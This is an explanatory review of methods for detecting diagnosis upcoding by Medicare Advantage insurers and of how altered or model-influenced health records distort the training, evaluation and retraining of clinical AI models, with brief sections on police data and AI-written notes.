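An auditor sees only the reported shares. Insurer A's 10% fits a true share of 5% and a λ of 10, but it also fits a true share of 9% and a λ of 50. The auditor therefore cannot calculate λ, but can find its lowest possible value by assuming that every reported diagnosis is false. That value is 5 for A and 3.7 for B. Auditors who ranked insurers by these values, from lowest to highest, would investigate B first, although B exaggerates less and has sicker members.

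The auditor can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would report for the same people. For A's members, A reports 10% and B would report 6.7%. For B's members, A would report 17% and B reports 13.7%. A's figure is higher in both cases, so A must have the lower λ. The true share affects both insurers' reports equally, so the auditor doesn't need to know it.

Nobody can observe what insurer B would have reported for insurer A's members, so Chang and colleagues estimate it from B's reports on similar people. This works only if the data include every characteristic that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their diagnoses. Each insurer must also have some chance of enrolling every type of person. If A covers only people in their sixties and B only people in their nineties, B has no reports on people similar to A's members.

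A more serious problem is that the model treats every remaining difference between insurers as gaming. An insurer that tested its members thoroughly and recorded diseases that others missed would rank as a gamer. The ranking is also relative, so one insurer will top it even if all of them are honest. It can help auditors choose which insurers to check, but it cannot show that any of them misreported.

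### Simulated reporters and real Medicare data

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 reporters, and chose each reporter's λ themselves. With their best method, an auditor who could check seven reporters would have caught 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% with an anomaly detector.

Those figures come from simulations with strong confounding, meaning that patients' health was correlated with their reporter's willingness to game. At the strongest level of confounding, ranking reporters by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random, which can happen when the reporters who game the most have the healthiest patients.

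Without confounding, the same causal method lost its advantage. On a measure that averages over every possible number of audits, it scored 0.61 and the anomaly detector 0.65, a difference well within the variation between runs. Two other causal methods scored 0.76 and 0.73, but they did worse than the first when confounding was strong. An auditor with real data would not know how strong the confounding was, or therefore which method to trust.

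The simulations also favour the causal methods because Chang and colleagues generated the data from their own model and gave the methods every relevant patient characteristic. The results show that the ranking works when its assumptions hold, but real insurers may not satisfy them.

The test on real data provides very little support. Chang and colleagues did not have private insurers' claims, so they used 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each state as a reporter. They ranked the states by how readily their providers recorded uncomplicated diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about the states' health care. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the for-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech providers (p = 0.036). The correlation with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals was 0.27 (p = 0.053).

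Chang and colleagues interpret this as consistent with more gaming by for-profit providers. But with 104 comparisons, about five should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Most doctors in traditional Medicare also earn nothing extra for recording diabetes, so there may have been little gaming to find. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and suggest running the ranking alongside existing audits for a while without acting on it.

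### False diagnoses do not kill people

Some of the same researchers later tried to estimate how many diagnoses are false, which the ranking cannot do. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) relies on diseases having consequences that false records of them lack. For example, metastatic cancer makes a person more likely to die within the year, but adding the code to a healthy person's record doesn't.

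Suppose a certain disease raises a group of patients' risk of dying within a year from 10% to 30%, an increase of 20 percentage points. If 100 patients have the diagnosis code for it and all of them have the disease, about 30 will die. If 25 of the codes are false, the expected number of deaths falls to 25, with 22.5 among the 75 patients who have the disease and 2.5 among the 25 who don't. An estimate based on the codes would then put the increase in risk at only 15 percentage points.

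The estimator works backwards from that gap:

share of false codes = (true effect in people with the code − observed effect in people with the code) ÷ true effect in people without the code

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ 0.20, or 25%.

The formula divides by the effect in people without the code because the false entries come from that group. If those people were younger and the disease would raise their risk by only 0.16, the same gap would imply that 31% of the codes were false. The observed effect comes from the insurer's records. The true effects come from traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to exaggerate, and are adjusted for differences between the patients.

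If more of an insurer's members actually develop the disease, the number of codes rises, but each real case is as dangerous as before, so the estimated share of false codes should not change. But a simple comparison of diagnosis rates would count the extra cases as misreporting.

### People who switched insurers

Zapzalka and colleagues applied this to 166,539 people who spent all of 2018 in traditional Medicare and joined a private insurer for at least part of 2019. The comparison group was 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The outcome was death in 2019. They adjusted for age, sex, race and the diagnoses recorded in 2018, before the private insurers had any influence on the records.

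The researchers could not check the estimates against the patients' true health, so they also tested two diagnoses that do not affect payment, where the share of false codes should be close to zero.

| Diagnosis | Affects payment | Estimated share of false codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and brain dysfunction | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |
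| Paralysis or weakness on one side | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6% to 19.2% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4% to 14.6% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1% to 13.3% |
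| Artificial openings for feeding or waste | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9% to 16.9% |

A share cannot be negative, so any negative estimate reflects chance. The intervals exclude zero for four of the eight payment diagnoses and for neither of the two others, which is the pattern misreporting would produce. The result for malnutrition is especially plausible, because private insurers had long reported it far more often than traditional Medicare did, and CMS later removed it from the payment model. But the intervals are wide, and two comparison diagnoses are too few for a strong check.

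The researchers also split the data into the four largest insurers and a fifth group for all the rest. In two of the five groups, the share of false codes for metastatic cancer was clearly above zero. An anomaly detector gave nearly the same rate for every diagnosis and insurer, whether or not the diagnosis affected payment.

The method's estimates are too uncertain to use unless the disease strongly affects the outcome, so the table includes only diagnoses that raise the risk of death by more than ten percentage points. That leaves out most of the codes that matter for Medicare's budget. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) lists the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the coding gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, including diabetes, severe obesity, major depression and chronic kidney disease. Only one of the ten, paralysis on one side, is in the table.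 Researchers could use a different outcome for the others, such as later amputation for diabetes, but only if the diagnosis strongly affects that outcome.

### When a true diagnosis looks false

The estimator assumes that a disease is equally dangerous in both programmes among patients with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption could fail if private insurers find milder cases. Suppose traditional Medicare records only severe malnutrition, which raises the risk of death by 0.20. An insurer screens its members and records 75 severe cases and 25 mild ones, which raise the risk by only 0.04. The insurer's average effect is 0.16, which is 20% below 0.20, so the formula gives a false-code rate of 20%, although all the codes are true.

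Better treatment would also make some diagnoses look invented. If an insurer's patients survived sepsis more often because they got antibiotics sooner, the sepsis code would predict fewer deaths, just as it would if some of the diagnoses were false.

The check on non-payment diagnoses only partly answers these objections. Better care in general should also have reduced deaths from delirium, and there was no sign of that. But insurers have a reason to search for mild cases of diseases that raise their payments, but not mild delirium. The method is therefore weakest at separating false codes from fuller recording of mild disease, which is the distinction insurers care about. Mild disease is unlikely to explain a code for metastatic cancer, so the evidence is stronger there than for malnutrition.

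Errors can also make an audit underestimate an insurer's false codes. If 10% of the codes in traditional Medicare are false too, the true effect appears to be 0.18 instead of 0.20. An insurer with 25% false codes and an observed effect of 0.15 would then get an estimate of 17%. This error is realistic, because Festa and colleagues found unconfirmed dementia codes in traditional Medicare. An insurer that added false codes mainly to frail people could also go undetected, because many of them would die even without the coded condition.

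Missing diagnoses are another source of error. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, estimate how many are missing from traditional Medicare using conditions that should be recorded every year. If 90% of the people with such a condition on record one year have it on record the next, they infer that doctors leave out about 10%. They use this figure to correct a comparison of how many new diagnoses appear in each programme and how soon.

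No researcher has Medicare data with each diagnosis labelled as true or upcoded. Enache and Rose therefore wrote software that simulates such data from a national survey of self-reported illnesses, which insurers' incentives affect less. In these simulations, missing diagnoses had little effect on their estimates but more on a measure similar to MedPAC's. They have not yet applied the method to real claims.

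### Random and targeted samples

Auditors cannot tell how common errors are overall from a sample that targets suspicious records, as CMS's newer chart audits do. They can estimate this from a random sample, but they then spend much of their time on records with nothing wrong.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off with data from the US tax agency, the IRS. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known.

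| How auditors chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error in the estimate of unreported tax | Typical variation between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted recovery | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed design | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The mixed design selects risky returns more often but gives every other return a known chance of selection. Auditors then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members, 100 of them high-risk. Auditors check half of the high-risk members and find 20 false records, which count as 40. They check 5% of the other 900 and find two false records, which also count as 40. The estimate is therefore 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Without weighting, it would be 22 in 95, or 23%.

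The mixed design's estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied about twice as much between runs as those from a random sample. This is because a single result in the low-risk group counts twenty times, so chance findings there can shift the estimate substantially. An agency that wanted a precise figure every year would need to audit more of the low-risk records.

A mixed sample would let CMS pursue suspicious insurers and also estimate an error rate for a whole contract. But reviewers would still accept false charts.

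### What hospital audits saved

Audits can also change what people do before anyone checks their records. Shi studied this in traditional Medicare, where private firms called recovery audit contractors review hospital claims. The firms keep 9% to 12.5% of the payments they correct, so they target claims that look wrong. In 2011 Medicare let them start reclaiming payments for patients who had not needed to be admitted. Software flagged claims, and a nurse or coder usually read the records. That year, 57% of these manual reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment.

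Because the firms chose their targets, heavily audited hospitals might have differed from others anyway. Shi therefore compared neighbouring hospitals in different firms' regions, since some firms audited much more aggressively than others. Where firms audited an extra 1% of admissions in 2011, hospitals admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. The drop was concentrated in stays of two days or less, and admissions stayed lower even after the audits slowed.

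Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it paid the firms, depending on how much of the reclaimed money it later gave back. In the lower estimate, 89% of the savings came from admissions that no longer took place and 11% from reclaimed payments. Shi estimates savings of about $9 billion nationwide from 2011 to 2015, though this assumes that all hospitals responded like those near the borders.

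Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending was a one-time rise in administrative costs in 2011. More heavily audited hospitals were more likely to install software that checks whether an admission meets an insurer's rules, which suggests some of the earlier admissions were mistakes rather than deliberate overbilling.

To test whether hospitals had turned away people who needed care, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted stays lasting past two midnights from these audits. Patients who reached a Florida emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to be audited. Hospitals began admitting fewer of the later arrivals, but those patients were no more likely to return within 30 days. Shi also found no bunching of recorded arrivals just before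 midnight, which would have suggested that staff were recording later arrivals as earlier ones.

The audits were unpopular. By mid-2014, 800,000 appeals were waiting for a hearing. Medicare suspended most of the audits and offered hospitals 68% of the disputed payments if they dropped their appeals. This cost Medicare about $1.5 billion.

This is strong evidence that audits can deter unnecessary admissions, but their effect on false entries is less certain. In the study's appendix, Shi reports that more heavily audited hospitals listed fewer diagnoses per claim, although their remaining patients were probably sicker. She takes this as a sign of less upcoding. Hospitals that feared an audit may also have left out true diagnoses that were hard to document. Recoding a random sample of charts from both sides of a border would show how many of the missing diagnoses were true.

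## Training and monitoring AI on altered records

A false diagnosis that auditors miss stays in the patient's record. A developer may later use that record to train a model that predicts disease, and a hospital may use similar records to check whether the model works.

The harm from an altered entry depends on whether the entry serves as an input, a label or an outcome. An input is information the model bases a prediction on. A label is the answer the model learns to give during training. An outcome is a result the hospital compares with the model's predictions once the model is in use.

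### Inputs, labels and outcomes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die within a year, and a malnutrition code raises the predicted risk. If staff start adding the code to well-fed patients' records because it brings in more money, the model will immediately overestimate those patients' risk. The hospital has a good chance of noticing this, because fewer patients will die than the model predicts.

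Models can fail even when every input is true. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models on years of intensive care records from a hospital that changed its record-keeping system in 2008. One model predicted which patients would die. After the change, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) fell by 0.29.

Altered labels are harder to notice. A model trained on malnutrition codes learns to predict which patients will get the code, whether because they are undernourished or because their clinic codes aggressively.

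A hospital can misjudge an unchanged model when the recorded outcomes change. In the earlier example, a clinic went from ten recorded diabetic patients to fifteen after an insurer began paying for the diagnosis. A model that correctly picked out the first ten now seems to miss a third of the diabetic patients, so the clinic retrains it until it finds all fifteen. Retraining has improved the model if the five new entries are true, but if they are false it has taught the model to repeat them, and the clinic's monitoring figures would be the same in both cases.

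Official definitions can change outcomes too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how guidelines began in 2016 to define sepsis by organ failure instead of general signs of inflammation. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers judged them by the new one.

### When the test data contain the same errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a code for some disease, and 20 of those codes are false. The other 80 have the disease, and nobody else does. Most of the false codes come from a company that assesses patients at home. Model A takes home visits into account, and model B ignores them.

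| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 80 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 72 | 72 |
| Flagged patients with a false code | 18 | 2 |
| Flagged patients with neither | 10 | 6 |
| Errors, judged by the codes | 20 | 32 |
| Errors, judged by the disease | 36 | 16 |

A developer would normally test both models on records held out of training. If those records came from the same hospital, model A would appear to classify 98.0% of patients correctly and model B 96.8%. The true figures, based on who is actually ill, are 96.4% for model A and 98.4% for model B. Testing on more of the hospital's records would not help, because they contain the same false codes. Testing at a hospital that does not use the home-visit company might reveal the problem.

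Model A scores so well against the codes because the false codes follow a pattern. If staff had made the same number of mistakes at random, neither model could have predicted them, and both would have looked worse than they were. The false entries in earlier cases often followed a pattern too. Kaiser's cachexia codes, for example, were concentrated in the region that ran a campaign to find the condition.

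### What the timing of a blood test reveals

Home visits caused errors in model A, but other data that reflect how staff work can be very informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covers all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For 272 laboratory tests, it compares how well the result and the timing of the order predicted three-year survival.

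Just having the test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Among patients who had the same test twice, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 tests. For 118 of those (68%), the timing was more useful than the result.

Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even if their counts were abnormal, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered at 4 am reflects their worry about the patient.

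The time of a blood test could easily stop being a sign that a doctor was worried, even if it was recorded accurately. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am so that the results were ready for the morning round, the model would rate healthy patients as high-risk. Staff might also order more tests at night if a higher score brought their ward an extra nurse. They would find it much harder to change a patient's white cell count on purpose.

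Agniel and colleagues did not test whether staff would respond like this, but they suggested that insurers could use such patterns to predict life expectancy or costs, which would give staff a financial reason to change them. They also said that models using these patterns would need updating as hospital routines changed. Their models were deliberately simple, and a model with a patient's full history might rely less on timing.

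Developers can at least measure how much a model depends on the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists frequent testing of sicker patients and testing prompted by a doctor's suspicion as sources of bias, and calculates how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions. If that contribution is large, the model is more likely to fail when the hospital changes its testing routine.

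### Performative prediction

A model can also change the records once people act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ (theta) stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to create:

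PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the settings that give the lowest loss on fixed data, but here changing the settings also changes the data. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and that each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the true rate by 0.2 points.

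| | Model predicts heads | Coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 70% |
| After one retraining | 70% | 74% |
| After two retrainings | 74% | 74.8% |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% |
| Model with the lowest average squared error | 83% | 77% |

Retraining produces a model whose predictions are correct. But a model that predicts an 83% chance of heads has a slightly lower average squared error, because its exaggerated prediction makes the outcome more certain. If heads stood for a patient's death, the model with the lowest error would cause more deaths than the stable, retrained one.

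Retraining does not always stabilize like this, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a broader result for models that learn continuously. These models stabilize no matter how the data respond, provided that over time they do about as well on average as the best single model would have done.

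But the records can be false even when the model is stable. If a model suggests false diagnoses and doctors accept them, the model could settle into predicting those diagnoses perfectly. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model always leads to the same data, which would not hold if an insurer changed its prices while the model was in use.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. The more a hospital acts on a model, the less it can learn from its records about what would have happened otherwise. In the worst case the paper considers, the predictions come true for the people in the developer's sample but fail in the wider population.

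### Retraining on outcomes that the model changed

Two teams simulated what happens when hospitals retrain a model on records that its own predictions have influenced. They studied opposite effects.

| | Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* | Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* |
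|---|---|---|
| The model predicts death | Wrongly | Correctly |
| The doctor's response | Gives comfort care instead of treatment | Treats the patient more intensively |
| Recorded outcome | Death | Survival |
| Effect of retraining | Similar patients seem more likely to die | Similar patients seem more likely to survive |

Both patients' records are accurate, because the first patient died and the second survived. The care and its results actually changed, so even a perfect audit would find no false entries.

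Adam and colleagues used about 31,000 intensive care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients died. Their model at first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted it, this false alarm rate kept rising as the team updated the model, but the AUC hardly changed. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the model flags more patients, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the rise in false alarms.

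Regular retraining made the model much better than a version that was never updated when this feedback was absent, but worse when it was present. The false alarm rate rose fastest when the team updated the model using only the newest records. It rose more slowly when they included all the earlier records, or when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because it assumes that every false alarm a doctor trusted led to a death.

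Vaid and colleagues used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, doctors saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

These results reflect both the lives saved and the simulation's assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. Averaged over all the retrainings, the share of survivors left unflagged fell from 60% to 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 41% when they prevented half. The assumption about neglect may explain why preventing ten times as many of the predicted deaths did not make the decline ten times worse.

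Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When simulated warnings from the first model prevented just 18 of those 404 deaths, the share of survivors that the second model left unflagged fell from 63% to 58%.

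Retraining is still useful when data changes for other reasons. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on visits from the next six years. The model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. A hospital therefore needs to know why its data changed before it decides whether to retrain.

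Scotland's health service faced this problem when developers built version 4 of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, because family doctors could already see version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors might act on the older score. If a doctor keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the new model's training data will contain the patient's risk factors but no admission.

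### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning patients random predictions before anyone builds the model. If patients with a random "yes" have different outcomes from those with a random "no", the predictions must be affecting the outcomes. A hospital cannot measure a model's influence just by comparing patients with high and low scores, because those patients differed to begin with.

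For the simplest case, they calculate the minimum number of people in each group as:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the shares of people who have the outcome after each prediction, and 3.841 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance. If a prediction raised the rate from 10% to 30%, about 31 people per group would be enough. An increase from 10% to 15% would take about 336, and one from 10% to 11% about 7,200. A reliable test would need larger groups, because groups of these sizes would detect a real effect only about half the time.

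Small effects can therefore be too expensive to find, and some tests would be unethical. For example, a hospital should not tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are about to die. It could more reasonably show genuine scores to only a random half of its doctors, provided nobody yet knew whether seeing the scores helped patients.

### Language models and billing codes

Developers also train and test language models on billing codes, usually treating one coder's answer as correct. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 notes. Only 73% of the codes used by either team were used by both. After auditors removed the codes that the notes did not support, agreement rose only to 77%. For one patient, the two coders had no codes in common, and only one had recorded the patient's quadriplegia,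 yet an auditor considered all their codes defensible.

Shing and colleagues at Amazon think much of this disagreement reflects coding habits. They rated each source on ten habits, such as how readily its coders infer a diagnosis from laboratory results. They gave these ratings to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and scored from 0 to 100 how closely the model's codes matched the source's.

For one set of outpatient records, the model scored 28.8 without this guidance and 55.2 with it. With instructions to code as liberally as possible, its score fell to 14.4. The guidance raised the model's scores on all four outpatient sets, but its score on hospital stays fell from 48.8 to 46.1.

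A model's score depends partly on how well it imitates local habits. If a hospital upcodes, a model that copies the hospital's codes will score better than one that codes accurately. The study did not examine why the habits arose, so it does not show that this happened. Its auditors checked the codes against the notes, not against the patients' health, so they would have missed a false statement in a note.

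*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that models trained on whole patient records may treat the effects of billing or documentation as signs of disease. Removing unusual records only partly solves this problem because it misses widespread practices.

### Notes written by AI as training data

Hospitals now store many notes drafted by AI scribes, and developers may train new models on them. According to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, one large medical group produced more than 2.5 million such notes within a year.

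Notes written by ambient scribes can lack details that doctors used to write down. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that scribes' notes were generally longer than family doctors' own notes but recorded fewer symptoms. The scribes often summarised the physical examination badly because doctors had not described their findings aloud in enough detail. When a note omits a finding, a model trained on it gets the same data whether the doctor found nothing or found something and did not mention it.

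He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when models learn only from other models' writing. They trained a model on real medical text and had it write new text, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that new text alone. They repeated this for four generations.

In an experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample of reports the researchers examined. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on real chest X-rays but used reports that earlier models had written. The share of reports that listed nothing urgent for a patient with a serious problem rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

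Two physicians corrected 100 discharge summaries. They had to rewrite 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two generations of models.

This is good evidence that such a loop can be harmful, but a collapse this rapid is unlikely in real hospitals, because doctors edit AI drafts and developers can still use older notes that people wrote. The text experiments also used small models, including GPT-2 from 2019. Some of the X-ray results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, the share of collapsed lungs that the models detected fell from 82% to 30%, but in another, they reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images.

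He and colleagues also tested remedies. Replacing some of the AI-written text with real reports slowed the decline, and replacing more slowed it further. Generating more AI text did not prevent the decline. When a quarter of the text was real, filtering out the worst AI reports left the model with a vocabulary of 93 words instead of 43, which is still far too few for useful radiology reports.

### Police records

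Police departments use software trained on their own records to predict where crime will happen. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions where the use or development of such software overlapped with documented unlawful or biased policing. It looked most closely at Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona. An early version of the paper lists falsified reports, planted evidence and unconstitutional searches among the practices that can distort police data.

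When officers plant drugs, they create a record of a crime that never happened. An unlawful search may uncover a real crime, but if officers search one neighbourhood more than another, the records for that neighbourhood will be more complete and make it appear more dangerous. Richardson and colleagues make a strong case that software could have learned from such records. To find out how much the records changed its predictions, someone would have to retrain the software without them and compare the results.

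Accurate records can also lead software to make wrong predictions. Adam and colleagues describe a 2018 mathematical model by Ensign and colleagues in which a police department sends patrols wherever it has discovered the most crime. Officers discover more crime where they patrol, so the department sends more of them there. If two areas have slightly different crime rates, all the patrols eventually go to one of them. Residents' crime reports should weaken this loop because they depend less on where officers are.

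Later evidence from federal sentencing suggests a similar risk. A model trained to identify major dealers from the crack weights Tuttle studied would partly learn whose weights prosecutors had raised past the 280-gram threshold. Those defendants were disproportionately Black and Hispanic, so the model could rate a Black defendant as a bigger dealer than a white defendant who had sold the same amount.

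### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Grouping similar fields protects a model when a hospital reorganises its records. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, combining raw fields into expert-defined clinical concepts reduced the fall in AUC for predicting deaths from 0.29 to 0.06. Grouping would not help with false entries, because a false malnutrition code would still count as malnutrition.

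Developers can also leave out patients whose care the model may have changed. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every new patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the patients with misleading outcomes, but it discards many of the sickest patients. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping patients when staff had acted on a prediction, or adding a field that marked them. Neither method fully restored the model's accuracy, and both require hospitals to track which predictions staff acted on. According to Mount Sinai, Vaid wants hospitals to do this.

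A model trained only on data from before an incentive began cannot learn from later upcoding, but its accuracy may decline as medicine and patients change. Older records can also miss true cases, as they did for dementia before Medicare Advantage began paying for it again. They are probably more useful for comparison than as the only training data. If models trained on old and new records differ mainly on diagnoses that now pay more, the developer should check those diagnoses first.

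Deaths are a useful outcome because they are hard to falsify, but hospital records can miss deaths that happen elsewhere. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database of lung cancer patients with the US National Death Index. The missing deaths made typical survival after one common treatment look about half a month longer than it was. In a simulated database that captured 63% of deaths, the error was 3.3 months. Linking records to a death register can correct this error, but it cannot break a feedback loop in which a model's own predictions lead to deaths.

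### Safeguards that are still proposals

He and colleagues want developers to know where each piece of training data came from. With edit logs, a developer could exclude diagnoses that an AI scribe suggested or that a doctor added months after the visit, though this would also remove some true diagnoses. To test the effect of excluding late additions, a developer could train one model with them and another without them, then compare both models' predictions with laboratory results.

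Regularly re-measuring a random sample of patients would address distorted test data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses hospitals that use a second AI system, called a judge, to check the first. It recommends that the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already assessed, which can show whether the judge has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, including some chosen at random and some that the judge rejected, because the fixed set may no longer resemble current patients.

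The clinicians would need new measurements as well as the chart to detect false entries. Suppose a hospital re-examined 300 randomly chosen patients with a certain diagnosis and found that 20% did not have the disease. The true share among all its patients with that diagnosis would probably be between about 15% and 25%. The hospital would also need to test some patients without the diagnosis to find missed cases.

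In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients without showing them to staff. Because the predictions cannot affect care, the trial gives the hospital a baseline for later comparisons. However, it does not remove false codes that staff add for reasons unrelated to the model, and it cannot show how doctors will react to the predictions.

Researchers seldom study those reactions in advance. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found only one that used simulated cases to evaluate a tool before deployment. The 14 doctors in that study mostly liked the tool, which detects tears in the aorta, but worried that it might bias their diagnoses. Two other studies evaluated tools that hospitals were already using.

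Hospitals could also set up alerts for changes in payment rules. These changes are often public well in advance, as with the return of Medicare Advantage payments for dementia. After such an alert, developers could have saved a copy of their model, paused automatic retraining and watched for a sudden rise in dementia codes. They could then have re-examined some of the newly diagnosed patients before deciding whether to train on the new codes.

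It is less clear when retraining should resume. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) says that retraining needs good labels, and a new payment rule may have just made them less reliable.
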